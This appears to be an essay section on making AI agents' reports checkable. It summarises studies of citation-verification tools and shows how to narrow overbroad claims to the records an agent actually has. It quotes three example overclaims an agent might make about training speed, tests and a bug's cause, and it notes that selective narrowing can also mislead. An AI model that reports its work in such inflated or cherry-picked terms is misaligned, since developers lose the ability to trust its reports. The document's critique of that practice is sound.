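Results are better when people have to check sources and the tool makes it easy. Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Gradients*, gave 15 experienced readers of research papers ten minutes to review the evidence for one claim in an AI-written answer. Their tool splits a cited sentence into small claims, shows excerpts for and against each one, and opens the source at the right passage. It can also expand the citations inside an excerpt. For comparison, the same people reviewed another claim with the ordinary answer and a chatbot that had all the sources. With the new tool, they opened excerpts in their sources a median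 of 20 times. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave their rewritten claims an average of 4.00, against 2.87 with the chatbot. With the chatbot available, most ignored the answer's citation links and went straight to it. Everyone was told to review the evidence, so the study can't show whether people would use the tool unprompted.

In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers and engineers at NASA edited drafts written by a language model. Their trust in the model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary source links and 3.68 when individual claims were linked to evidence. But they kept about as much of the draft with the claim links as with the ordinary ones (0.75 against 0.73, where 1 means no edits). Questions from a prepared list got instant answers, but participants' own questions took around 90 seconds, which may have discouraged some from investigating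 further.

What the pointer leads to also matters. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had 162 people judge AI-generated answers about three news articles, with 70 percent of the answers correct on average. Each person saw one kind of support:

| Support | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 71.5 percent | 85.7 percent |
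| Three relevant passages | 33 seconds | 64.7 percent | 83.1 percent |
| Explanation by an AI | 25 seconds | 86.5 percent | 80.8 percent |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people with AI explanations missed significantly more of the wrong answers. The prompt asked the model to justify each answer, so more balanced explanations might do less harm. Answers that combined several facts were harder to judge, and the full article helped significantly more with those than the explanation did. The researchers excluded people who left the support unopened most of the time, so the results apply only to readers who usually open it.

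A pointer should therefore lead to the record itself, with any explanation kept separate. At 33 seconds per claim, a reader would need 55 minutes to check a report with 100 claims. An agent can save the reader time by marking the few claims on which a decision depends, and programs can check the links and arithmetic for the others.

### Narrowing a claim to the records

When evidence for a claim is missing or too expensive, the agent can claim less. Let S be the set of cases that a general claim covers, and R the part of S that the agent has records for. If something is true of every case in S, it is also true of every case in R, so

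P(true throughout R) ≥ P(true throughout S).

The narrower claim is at least as likely to be true, but it tells the reader less. The three invented sentences could become:

| Original | Narrowed version | What the reader gains | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The change speeds training by 8 percent across runs." | "We ran each job once with each optimizer. With the new one, the 60-hour job finished 8 hours sooner and the four 10-hour jobs took as long as before." | Knows where the saving came from and that it rests on one comparison | A forecast for other jobs |
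| "No tests regressed." | "Of the 2,400 tests that passed before the change, 2,377 passed after it and 23 did not run. No test checks the loss after a restart." | Can look into the 23 tests, and can see why the suite missed the spike | A quick assurance that the change is safe |
| "The bug stems from the optimizer change." | "The loss now spikes when training resumes, which it did not do 64 commits ago. We suspect the optimizer change but have not reverted it." | Knows that the cause is a guess and which experiment would test it | A settled diagnosis |

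A reader can check the narrowed versions in minutes from existing files, without repeating any training. But they lengthen the report from 19 words to 80, and the reader has to decide what the findings mean for other jobs, often knowing less about the code than the agent does.

Narrowing a claim can also mislead. "The 60-hour job finished 8 hours sooner" is true, but it omits the four jobs that didn't improve. When narrowing a claim, the agent should still cover all the relevant records, including the unfavourable ones.

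If the agent has a view about what to do next, it can add one judgement, marked as such: "We would keep the new optimizer for long jobs, but only after fixing the spike." This advice is based on the three narrowed statements, and a developer who thinks one long job is too little evidence can reject it without disputing any of the facts.
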